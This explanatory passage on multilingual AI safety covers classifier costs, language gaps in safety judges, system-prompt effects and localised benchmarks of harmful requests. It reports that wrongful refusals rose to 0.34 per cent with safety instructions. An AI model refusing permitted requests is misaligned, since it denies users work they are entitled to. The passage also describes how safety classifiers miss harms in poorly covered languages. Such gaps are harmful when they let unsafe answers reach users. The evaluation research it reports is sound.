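A separate classifier can check requests or answers without changing the model, so it need not reduce the model's ability in maths, but each check requires extra computation. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* warns that its classifier can take considerable time and computing power. The company uses smaller, faster classifiers to select what its own internal classifier should check, and sometimes runs that check while the user is already receiving an answer. An unsafe answer may then be visible briefly before the system intervenes.

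A classifier can also have the same language gaps as the model it protects. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard in 14 languages with general knowledge questions, which measure comprehension rather than harm detection. Neuwinger and colleagues used the larger version of this classifier to judge answers in up to 60 languages. On a sample of 5,000 answers, two other judges gave main results in the same direction, but all three could still miss the same harms in languages they handle poorly.

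Adding instructions to the system prompt takes far fewer resources than retraining. On Claude.ai, where Anthropic supplies such instructions, Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses 99.53 per cent of the time, almost five points more than without a system prompt. Wrongful refusals rose from zero to 0.34 per cent. These rates are pooled across languages, so the weakest language may have gained more or less than the others.

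### Harms that depend on local law or culture

All these remedies depend on the model or classifier recognising a request as harmful. A translated English request usually keeps its English references, so it doesn't test whether a model can recognise a local extremist group or a slur used in only one region. If the model hasn't learned the slur, the request's hidden state may lie among those of harmless requests, and a perfectly parallel refusal direction would not help. Neuwinger and colleagues argue that such cases depend on how much the model has learned about a culture, not on how well that knowledge transfers.

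A language model wrote a description of relevant groups, organisations, events and institutions for each language, and these references filled the slots in translated requests. Most models answered fewer of these localised requests than of the requests that were only translated, though Apertus-8B answered more. The decrease in most models may be because a named extremist group makes the harm more obvious.

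The requests on which a model failed with local fillings only partly overlapped with those on which it failed with generic ones, though. When the researchers held the wording fixed, the two sets of failed requests had a Jaccard index of 0.40 to 0.45. If the sets were equal in size, about 60 per cent of the requests in each would also be in the other. Of the failures that occurred with only one kind of filling, about 45 per cent occurred only with local references.

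Neuwinger and colleagues take this as evidence that localised requests reveal problems that translation misses. But a nearly even split could also occur if models respond inconsistently to any change of filling. In the same study, testing only one filling per template missed about half of the templates that could produce an unsafe answer. Comparing two sets of generic fillings in the same way would show how much of the difference is cultural.

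The benchmark also adapts its requests from English and keeps the original harm labels for every variant. It therefore includes local versions of harms in the English set but misses types of harm absent from that set. The original label may also be too mild for a variant if a local reference makes the request more serious.

Local law is a further problem because a user's language does not identify their country. Someone who asks in English how to grow cannabis at home may live in Canada, where it is legal in most provinces, or in Singapore, where it is a serious offence. Users in both countries would get the same answer whether the model used a shared concept of harm or a separate one for English. The model needs the user's location, the local rules and a policy on which of them to enforce. Holocaust denial is a crime in Germany but not in the United States, and a developer has to decide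 how to handle it in both countries, whatever language the user writes in.
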